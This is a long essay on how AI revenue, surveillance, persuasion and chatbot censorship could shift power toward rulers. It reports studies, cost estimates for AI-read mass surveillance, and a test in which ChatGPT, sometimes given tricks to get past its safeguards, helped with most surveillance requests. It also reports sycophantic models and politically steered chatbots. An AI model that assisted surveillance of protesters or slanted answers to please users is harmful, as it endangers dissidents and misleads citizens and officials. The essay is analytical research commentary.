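*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data from the 2011 version of Haber and Menaldo's study and found that the result depended on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. In most of the years Haber and Menaldo studied, governments had little oil money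 to spend, so their analysis could easily miss an effect that began when governments got that money.

Later research mostly supports this view. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* isolated the effect of oil by using petroleum geology, which politics cannot change, and also found that oil impedes democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a negative effect overall. He also describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia in which taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while windfalls did not.

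However, the evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is much stronger than the evidence that it brings down democracies. Some of the studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no effect, or harm only where institutions are weak. Still, studies of local politics in countries including Brazil, India and the United States found that windfalls helped elected incumbents stay in office longer.

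### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still a democracy. It was a stable democracy from independence in 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, long before it found oil. It saved the proceeds in a public fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, when Drago and Laine wrote.

Other countries show a similar pattern. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Oil usually reduced democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics either.

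Norway's example offers limited reassurance about AI because about 70% of the state's revenue still came from sources other than petroleum, and Norwegians still staffed the ministries, the army and the oil platforms. A state that got 90% of its revenue from AI, and used AI to do its work, would need its citizens far less.

Autocracies also differ in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 per head. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers of oil states spend on welfare when they fear for their survival. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones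 would have less to fear, and that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can later withdraw them. Even if Eibl and Hertog are right, better healthcare did not give Omanis the power to replace their sultan.

### Where AI differs from oil

Companies can move AI profits to other countries, which they cannot do with an oil field. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies already cut their taxes by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that lost its wage taxes and could not collect from AI companies would be short of money, so it would still need its remaining taxpayers. Oil states were in roughly this position before the 1970s, when their oil enriched foreign companies.

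Owners who can leave also have leverage. In the example, the ruler who relies on labour for 10 units gets 90 from elsewhere. If repression drove away 3% of that, he would lose 2.7 units, more than the 2.5 he gains from repression. But AI companies might not object to the repression of people they neither employ nor sell to. They would be more likely to use their leverage to get low taxes or cheap electricity. Power inside the state would then shift from millions of taxpayers to a few owners, which in selectorate theory means a smaller winning coalition.

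Governments that host the leading AI companies might gain a large new source of revenue, while those whose citizens only use the products might lose wage taxes and gain little to replace them. A poor government in the second group might depend more on foreign companies and donors without becoming less accountable at home.

Citizens of a democracy would keep their votes after losing their jobs. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is a serious objection to the idea that governments look after people only when they earn money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections can continue but matter less and less, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' cooperation faces fewer consequences for ignoring them. Which side is right depends largely on whether officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to help a government stay in power after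 voters reject it.

Institutions that existed before the windfall could also help, as they did in Norway. Drago and Laine acknowledge that financial incentives do not determine what a society will do, because cultures and institutions change slowly. The history of oil-rich countries gives established democracies some reason for confidence, but gives people living under autocrats very little. In all of those countries, however, people still ran the institutions, whereas AI could replace tax inspectors and judges' clerks at the same time as it replaced taxpayers.

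### Token taxes and shares in AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Developers usually charge customers for these tokens, and a 10% tax would add 10 cents to every dollar of tokens sold. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so companies could not avoid it by moving profits abroad. The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect how the model worked internally.

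The tax would have to reach people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where there may be no sale to tax and no cloud company to check usage. Irwin and colleagues list this as an open problem, and they also discuss the risk that countries with powerful AI industries would block the tax. Their design leaves another gap because it taxes only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with a model would apparently pay nothing on the tokens it used, so the government would have to tax its profits or products instead.

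Even a token tax that worked perfectly would replace the government's lost revenue but not the workers' leverage. It could also create the kind of income that makes rentier states unresponsive. To protect citizens, the tax would need rules that a ruler could not change alone, such as a legislature's control over spending or a guaranteed payment to every resident. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. International competition is another obstacle. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that let its companies reinvest the money.

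Another remedy is to spread ownership of AI companies and data centres widely, so that people receive dividends when they no longer receive wages. A public fund like Norway's could do this, but whoever controlled the government might control the fund. If citizens held the shares themselves, they could pay for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties without relying on the state. But a small shareholder cannot stop production as a striking worker can, and a ruler with obedient police could confiscate the shares. Citizens would therefore need real voting power over the companies, and courts able to defend it. Carvalho adds competition policy, since dividends would give people little protection if one or two companies controlled most of the economy.

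Keeping human work valuable would best preserve the old bargain, because a government would still need its citizens' work and taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* favours developing technologies that make people more capable over those that replace them. But this approach works only while a person using AI does better or cheaper work than AI alone, and companies would have a strong incentive to drop the person as soon as that changed.

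## Watching the population

A ruler who no longer needs his citizens' taxes may still fear their resistance, and to prevent it he has to find out who is planning it. Cheaper surveillance would also make repression more likely to be worthwhile for him, as in the budget example.

Watching a whole population used to take a very large staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1988, according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a revised estimate of 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, up from 174,000. In a country of 16 million, that makes about one employee or informer for every 57 people, and the country's leaders relied on them to report honestly. AI could do much of this work with far fewer people, but it helps with some parts much more than others.

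### From a conversation to an arrest

Before the police can arrest a dissident, someone has to collect information, link the records about each person, work out what they mean and choose whom to act against.

The Stasi collected much of its information through informers, who worked or socialised with the people they reported on, and through staff who listened to telephone calls and summarised them. Phones, payment systems and cameras now record much of the same information automatically. This automatic recording began before modern AI, which can also search hours of video for a face or a number plate and turn speech into text. Companies hold many of these records, and a government can demand them, steal them or, where the law allows, buy them.

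Linking paper records was slow because a clerk had to search card indexes by hand. A database can match records in moments if they share an identity number, and facial recognition can match them even if they don't. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that it combines medical, location, utility and communications data about the Uyghur minority, and also draws on a database of second-hand cars.

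Interpretation was harder to automate. A keyword search finds every message that contains the word "protest" but misses friends who agree to "go for a walk" in the main square. Until recently, only a person could read a conversation on any subject and judge what the speakers meant. Language models can now attempt this, so they probably change this step of surveillance more than any other.

Choosing targets does not require advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform uses modern image recognition to collect information, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites investigations that found that simple fixed rules determined who was detained. A government that cares little about mistakes can use such rules to detain very large numbers of people. Police officers still have to make the arrests, and software saves the least labour at that step.

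### The price of reading the files

The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents. A metre of stacked paper contains about 10,000 sheets, so 111 kilometres of shelves full of ordinary paper would hold about 1.1 billion sheets. Suppose each sheet has 500 tokens of text and a language model costs $1 per million tokens it reads. Suppose also that a human reader needs two minutes per sheet and costs $50,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. These are round numbers for illustration, and real prices differ a good deal between models.

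| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets | 111,000 metres × 10,000 | 1.11 billion |
| Text | 1.11 billion × 500 tokens | 555 billion tokens |
| Cost of the model | 555,000 million-token units × $1 | $555,000 |
| Human reading time | 1.11 billion × 2 minutes | 37 million hours, or 18,500 working years |
| Cost of human readers | 18,500 × $50,000 | $925 million |

The model costs less than a thousandth as much as human readers. It would still be cheaper at any price below $1,600 per million tokens.

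But the Stasi's employees did more than read. One regiment guarded party and government buildings, which a language model could not have done. A model also cannot read paper files until someone has scanned them. By March 2021 the Stasi Records Archive had digitised about 4.95 million pages, less than half a per cent of the estimated number of sheets.

A modern state has far more text to read, and most of it is already digital. If 16 million people each produced 10,000 tokens of messages and transcribed speech a day, they would produce 160 billion tokens in total. At the same assumed price, a model could read them all for $160,000 a day, or about $58 million a year. Reading the same text without a model would take 1.3 million people working eight-hour days, or one in twelve of the population. The model's cost excludes transcription, storage and checking its conclusions, but even several times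 that sum would be small for a national government. A government with access to its citizens' conversations would therefore no longer have to leave most of them unread for lack of staff.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

The most detailed evidence that surveillance prevents unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.

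Local security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but neither protesters nor police can control. They took 18 measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather predicted led to an even larger rise in purchases,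 of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments also recruited fewer officers and placed a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs instead of patrols. The technology appears to have replaced some of the people local governments relied on to keep order, and to have made the analysts who interpret its results more important.

Measuring whether facial recognition reduced unrest was harder. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings protesters onto the streets had a smaller effect where police already owned more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at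 least half, but cameras without facial recognition had no such effect.

Prefectures that buy a lot of AI might have less unrest because they are richer or better run. As a placebo test, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. If good administration explained the result, these purchases should also have coincided with less unrest, but they had no detectable effect. Past unrest and local politicians' career prospects didn't explain the pattern either.

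The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the result is significant only at the 10% level, which means that if the technology did nothing, chance could still produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten. Although police decisions don't affect the weather, they did affect how much AI each prefecture owned, so some other measure that police adopted at the same time might explain part of the apparent suppression.

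### How repression helped the companies

Selling to the police also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues call a security contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten (48.6%) more software products than it otherwise would have. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Contracts with hospitals and other non-security bodies in places with similar unrest led to a smaller increase, so government business alone does not seem to explain the gain. One likely reason is that police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of data that they could also use to develop commercial products.

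Companies with a politically motivated contract also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The absolute increase was only 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, because very few of these companies exported anything. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

Together, the results suggest a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help the companies improve it, and the better technology suppresses later unrest. The cycle could let an autocracy keep innovating in this field without giving its citizens more freedom. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They infer political motives from the timing of contracts, since the contracts do not state them. Most of the new products were modest improvements, and a study of facial-recognition companies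 cannot show whether their growth drew money and talent away from other industries. The cycle may fail if, for example, entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize their businesses.

The cycle could spread through trade. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* reports that the same economists were preparing a paper on China's exports of facial recognition. An importing government could get the technology without a large domestic AI industry, but it would depend on a foreign supplier for updates and repairs. In the same article, Beraja says the findings do not contradict earlier research showing that democratic institutions generally help economies grow.

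### Surveillance in democracies and autocracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* extends the evidence beyond China by comparing systems in six countries. It describes how the systems work but does not measure their effect on unrest. Moscow's metro introduced one of them, Sfera, to let passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some former protesters also reported arrests before major holidays, when no demonstration had begun. Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the security services, so it did not prevent the payment system from being used for policing.

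In the United States, cameras from the private company Flock Safety read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Homeowners' associations and businesses own many of them and can share the data with the police. Federal agencies have used informal sharing to get around state laws. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but investigations found many entries too vague for an auditor to check. Because control of the network is dispersed, no ruler commands it, but no single institution can easily stop its misuse either. British police use facial recognition from vans, and independent auditors found that officers had wide discretion over how to use it.

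Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned SlimmeCheck, a system it had developed to detect welfare fraud, after audits found bias and the city's own data showed that it performed worse than the existing process. In tests, it had wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. Officials could justify the decision because they had tested the system against a clear standard and published the results, which a secret police force has little reason to do.

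The six cases cannot show how common abuse is in either kind of regime. *From Democracies to Autocracies* selected systems with enough public information in English and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that prevent them to later research. But the comparison shows that a democratic government may already own tools that a less scrupulous successor could turn against the opposition. The ability of courts and journalists to expose such abuse in time matters more than the accuracy of the cameras.

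### Language models as assistants to the watchers

None of those six systems relies on a language model, and the public evidence of governments using one for surveillance is much thinner. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, recounts OpenAI's report that it banned a group of accounts it traced to China in February 2025. The users had ChatGPT debug a social media monitoring tool meant to find human-rights demonstrations and send information about them to the Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to translate protest announcements and write sales pitches. ChatGPT thus helped people build and sell a surveillance tool, but this does not show that it read the intercepted posts for the government.

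Democracies have also started to use language models to process intelligence. Hussain cites investigations of a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They reported that the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, included a language model that searched and summarised intelligence reports. It is unclear how far the military relied on this model. But a model that can summarise reports about a foreign army could also summarise reports about a domestic opposition party.

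Hussain also tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests to the free public version, which gave substantive help with 73. Half of the requests used no trick to get around the safeguards, and ChatGPT helped with 33 of those 55. The set included tasks an ordinary engineer might have good reason to carry out, and Hussain warns that the rates describe only these requests. Turning advice into a working system also takes much more work. Still, a small police force with few programmers could get useful help from a product anyone can open in a browser.

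Stricter refusals would do little to stop a large state, which can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published) on its own computers and train it to comply. OpenAI could discover and ban the accounts because their users worked through its service. No developer can see what an intelligence agency does on its own machines, so threat reports probably miss the most capable users and are weak evidence of how common such use is.

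Hackers can also use AI to steal a government's records. Hussain mentions a reported attack in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people. A government that gathers all its records in one place to watch its citizens gives a foreign intelligence service one very valuable target.

### Three hundred thousand false alarms

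Accurate software can still accuse mostly innocent people when the people it is looking for are rare. Let b be the share of the population who are real targets, s the share of targets that the system flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is a real target is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

In August 2018, according to Beraja and colleagues, a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, ordered a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. Suppose a government monitored 30 million people for signs that they were organising protests, and 3,000 of them were. Suppose its system caught 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. The table compares this with using an equally accurate system to monitor 1,000 military officers, 10 of whom are plotting a coup.

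| | Population | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 30,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Real targets | 3,000 | 10 |
| Real targets flagged | 2,700 | 9 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 299,970 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a real target | 0.9% | 48% |

More than 99% of the people flagged in the general population are innocent. Even if the rate of mistakes were cut to one in a thousand, a flagged person would have only about an 8% chance of being an organiser. Combining several independent signs would help more, but the signs are often related. For example, a journalist who attends protests will probably also exchange messages with their organisers.

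Checking every case would require much of the labour that the software saved. If each of the roughly 303,000 flagged people needed a day's investigation, the work would occupy about 1,200 officers for a year. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish within a year, but the check would be almost worthless. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender, a military AI system, had identified as a militant in Gaza, and checked only that the person was male. The system reportedly misidentified about 10% of people. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria in international law.

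A ruler may tolerate many mistakes because the system can frighten people away from organising even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent. In the example, an organiser has a 90% chance of being flagged and an innocent person a 1% chance, so avoiding protest is much safer. But a government that punished everyone it flagged would give 300,000 loyal or indifferent families a grievance. In a democracy, these mistakes should reach courts and newspapers if the people affected learn why the police targeted them.

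Watching officials and officers is much more practical. Almost half of the flagged officers in the example are plotters, and a loyal security service could investigate all 19 in a few weeks. Insiders have also overthrown far more autocrats than crowds have, so an autocrat may gain more from monitoring his generals than from reading everyone's messages. But plotters in high positions have some protection, because they may know how the system works or, in the most dangerous case, run it.

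### Bad data, evasion and the knock on the door

Real systems work with worse information than these calculations assume. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that many of the US police databases linked to Flock cameras are often outdated or wrong, so an officer may stop a driver over a matter a court settled long ago. In Gaza, Lavender treated frequent changes of phone or address as signs of militancy, although war forces ordinary people to change both. The Xinjiang platform has used facial expressions and skin pores as signs of danger. Language models can also misread a joke or a dialect and still write a convincing summary.

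Protesters can also adapt by leaving their phones at home, covering their faces, paying in cash and discussing plans in person. Each precaution has drawbacks, and where almost everyone carries a phone, leaving it behind may itself look suspicious. A small group of friends can manage this better than a movement, which has to tell thousands of strangers where to meet. Surveillance may therefore reduce mass protests without reducing the number of small, careful conspiracies.

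Information alone cannot keep a government in power. Someone must still act on it, and a crowd of 100,000, like the one in Bucharest that turned on Ceauşescu, is too large to arrest. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, when the Stasi was close to its largest size and had informers in many workplaces.

Surveillance helps a ruler most before a crowd forms. Detaining a few dozen organisers the day before a march takes far fewer officers than dispersing it, and nobody has to order them to fire on fellow citizens. Protesters in Moscow have reported early arrests that fit this pattern. The ruler can then depend on a smaller group of police, chosen for their loyalty and paid well, but any one of them can still warn the person they are about to arrest.

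## Controlling what citizens and rulers are told

Early arrests can stop a protest but leave the complaint behind it unresolved. A government that could change what people believe would need fewer arrests. It might use AI to persuade people in conversation, restrict what chatbots tell them, or fill the web with text that chatbots learn from. Software may also select the facts that reach the ruler, which gives power to whoever controls the selection.

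### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how well this works. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

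Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, raised it by 8.3 points. AI beat the ordinary people by 8.2 points, the debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

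The advantage seems to come from how much the models write. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, so a government might lose little by lying.

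Most of the effect wore off. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from chance. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might preserve or increase the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

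Reaching enough people is also difficult. If 2% of an electorate had one such conversation, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about a quarter of a point, and the increase would shrink to less than 0.04 points several months later. Participants in the experiments were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign for that long unpaid. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with the public, but this does not show that it changes votes.

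In an open contest, rival parties could use equally persuasive models and partly cancel out each other's influence. A government that had silenced its rivals would face no such opposing persuasion. Even in an open contest, the companies that supply the models could favour one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. These companies also have reach that a campaign lacks, because hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every week.

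### Rules for chatbots

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Companies have to make their models comply to stay in business, so the government does not need an official to read every conversation.

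In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while none of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

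Refusal rates differed far more by the country where a model was made than by the language of the question. This counts against the idea that Chinese models refuse more because they learn from text that is already censored, since they should then be much more willing to answer in English. The gap between Chinese and other models also narrowed on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, and the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2025.

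In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They changed only the place in each request. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
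| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in Chinese cities. Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research found that Chinese internet censors had a similar priority, often leaving criticism online but removing posts that could help a crowd form.

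US models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so Chinese law cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and US models was 18 points wider for harmful political requests than for comparable non-political ones. With only eight models, this difference could easily be chance, so it does not establish that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general.

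This kind of censorship may be harder to notice than a blocked website, because a chatbot usually gives some reply and the user may not realise what it has left out. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, 23% of the answers evaded the request without openly refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels. In English, 2% did so.

Models from other countries also refuse some political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about political figures born in Russia. Safety filters made the public version of Google's Gemini refuse most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals in the study occurred only because a model did not recognise the name. Where several companies compete, a user who gets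 no answer can try another model. That is harder in China, which has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence foreign models that it does not regulate. Developers train language models on text from the web, where state media is usually free to read while many independent newspapers charge. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or had distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded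 those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training the open-weight model Llama 2 further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news about the same events had a weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy.

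Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the evidence about their models is indirect. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Assessors who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Other commercial models showed a similar difference, including on questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries whose national language few people speak elsewhere, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free.

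*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that a model's bias between countries originates in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how it answers. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of seven finished models towards China and two away from it, a split that could be chance. But before post-training, all seven had moved at least slightly towards China, as one would expect if the training data mattered. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found the same shift in every model it tested, though it could not prove the cause. State-written text probably tilts models, and developers can then strengthen or reverse the tilt.

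These studies measured the models' answers, not what readers came to believe. Judging by the persuasion experiments, the effect of a single slanted answer would mostly fade within months. But someone who consulted the same model every day would keep getting slanted answers, without a state newspaper's name to alert them to the bias.

The influence that Waight and colleagues found may be unintentional, but a government could also seek it deliberately. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites this network to explain why the model's developers filtered their Russian-language data, particularly on subjects where Russian law suppresses other views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, could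 help other developers recognise such text. But filtering also lets developers decide which governments' views to leave out.

### Choosing what a minister reads

Governments receive far more reports and letters than ministers can read, so someone has to summarise them. Staff in the US Congress already use AI to deal with letters from constituents, according to Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*. A more capable system could choose which reports matter, condense them and recommend what to do.

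Suppose a minister receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 warn of a food shortage, and an AI adviser picks 20 for her to read. If it picks at random, there is about a 35% chance that she sees no warning. If it is half as likely to pick a warning as any other report, the chance rises to about 59%. The reports she reads may all be accurate, so fact-checking them would not reveal the bias. Someone would have to compare them with a random sample of the other 980.

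The ministry that supplies the reports could introduce such a bias by leaving some out, the contractor who sets up the system could write slanted instructions, or the developer could train the model to favour certain conclusions. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Bias in a minister's briefing would probably be harder to notice, because few people see the briefing, whereas the public could see what Grok was writing. If a dictator relied on a single AI adviser, a security chief who controlled it could decide which plots the dictator heard about.

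Bias can also arise unintentionally. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its user, can make people more certain of mistaken beliefs, as Marcus reports in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, a post about a Princeton study. A minister may trust such a model more than a human flatterer because the model has no career to protect. As with military AI, using models from different developers would help if they did not all rely on the same reports.

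### The autocrat's information problem

Even an honest adviser can mislead a ruler if people are afraid to tell the truth. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make this worse in autocracies. Frightened officials report success and frightened citizens praise the government. An AI system that learns from this material makes the ruler's policies look popular, so he continues them and treats the remaining critics as a small, hostile minority. As criticism becomes more dangerous, the system has fewer honest accounts to learn from. Democracies also use biased systems, but people treated unfairly can protest or seek redress, which helps expose the mistake.

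Let t be the share of people who really support the ruler, and h the share of his opponents who pretend to. The support that the system measures is

t + (1 − t)h

If 40% of citizens support a ruler and 80% of the rest pretend to, he appears to have 88% support. Suppose a failed policy then cuts his real support to 30%, while harsher punishment makes 95% of his opponents pretend. His measured support rises to 96.5%. Reading more of the citizens' messages would not correct the error, because they would contain the same pretence.

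Rulers had this problem long before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes bad decisions more likely.

The opposing view is that a ruler can use better monitoring to learn what elections and a free press would otherwise have revealed. He could learn about discontent from people's purchases, searches and private messages, without asking anyone's opinion or risking his office. Satellite images can show a failed harvest even if every local official reports a good one. In the formula's terms, the government would be looking where h is lower.

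But h may rise in those places once people realise that the government is watching them. Autocrats have sometimes tolerated criticism because it exposes corrupt officials and failing policies. AI censorship may be less selective. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when the requests involved no organising. Most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so confusion does not explain the refusals. Liu and colleagues argue that these refusals deprive the ruler of useful information. A company could still record the requests its model refused, so much of the loss would come later, as users learned what not to ask.

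Evidence that surveillance reduces protest does not show that it keeps rulers well informed, since police can identify the organisers of a march without the government learning why people joined it. A better test would compare reports from a government's AI systems with facts that fear cannot distort, such as crop yields measured by satellite. If Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, the reports should be too optimistic, especially in the most repressive provinces, and should become less accurate after officials adopt AI. If monitoring can replace elections and a free press as a source of information, the errors should shrink and the government should abandon failing policies sooner. Anonymous surveys could be used to check reports of political support in the same way. However, autocracies rarely publish their internal reports, so researchers may have to wait for a leak or, as with the Stasi,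 for the regime to fall.

How much AI helps a ruler stay informed may depend on the subject. It seems more likely to help him learn about harvests and traffic than about the loyalty of generals who know how his systems work.

### Citizens with the same tools

Citizens can use AI to argue their own case. Government agencies often ignore general complaints and pay more attention to specific ones, which take time and knowledge to write. Schneier on Security points out that AI makes writing specific complaints much easier, and cites a 2025 estimate that people used AI to help write a fifth of submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Small charities and local campaigns, which cannot afford many canvassers, could also gain from cheap AI persuasion.

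The same tools can drown out real opinions. In 2017, US broadband companies organised millions of fraudulent comments against internet regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour of it. Agencies that receive more comments than they can read may use AI to sort and summarise them. Officials could then use it to understand objections or to dismiss them more efficiently. Publishing the original comments would let journalists check the official summary with a different AI model.

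People can check chatbots in a similar way, by putting the same question to models from several countries. Pan and Xu have published their 145 questions for this purpose. Help with organising is harder to get where people need it most. Two small open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 37% of the requests set in China, far fewer than the leading Chinese models did. Anyone with a suitable computer can run such a model privately. An organiser in Shanghai could use one to draft a petition, but would still have to circulate it on networks where the police can read it.

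## Turning an AI lead into economic dominance

A bloc that leads in AI might hope to grow so rich that it no longer needs other countries as customers, suppliers or allies. Its chances depend largely on how quickly other countries can copy what it has. If the models are open-weight, rival governments can download them.

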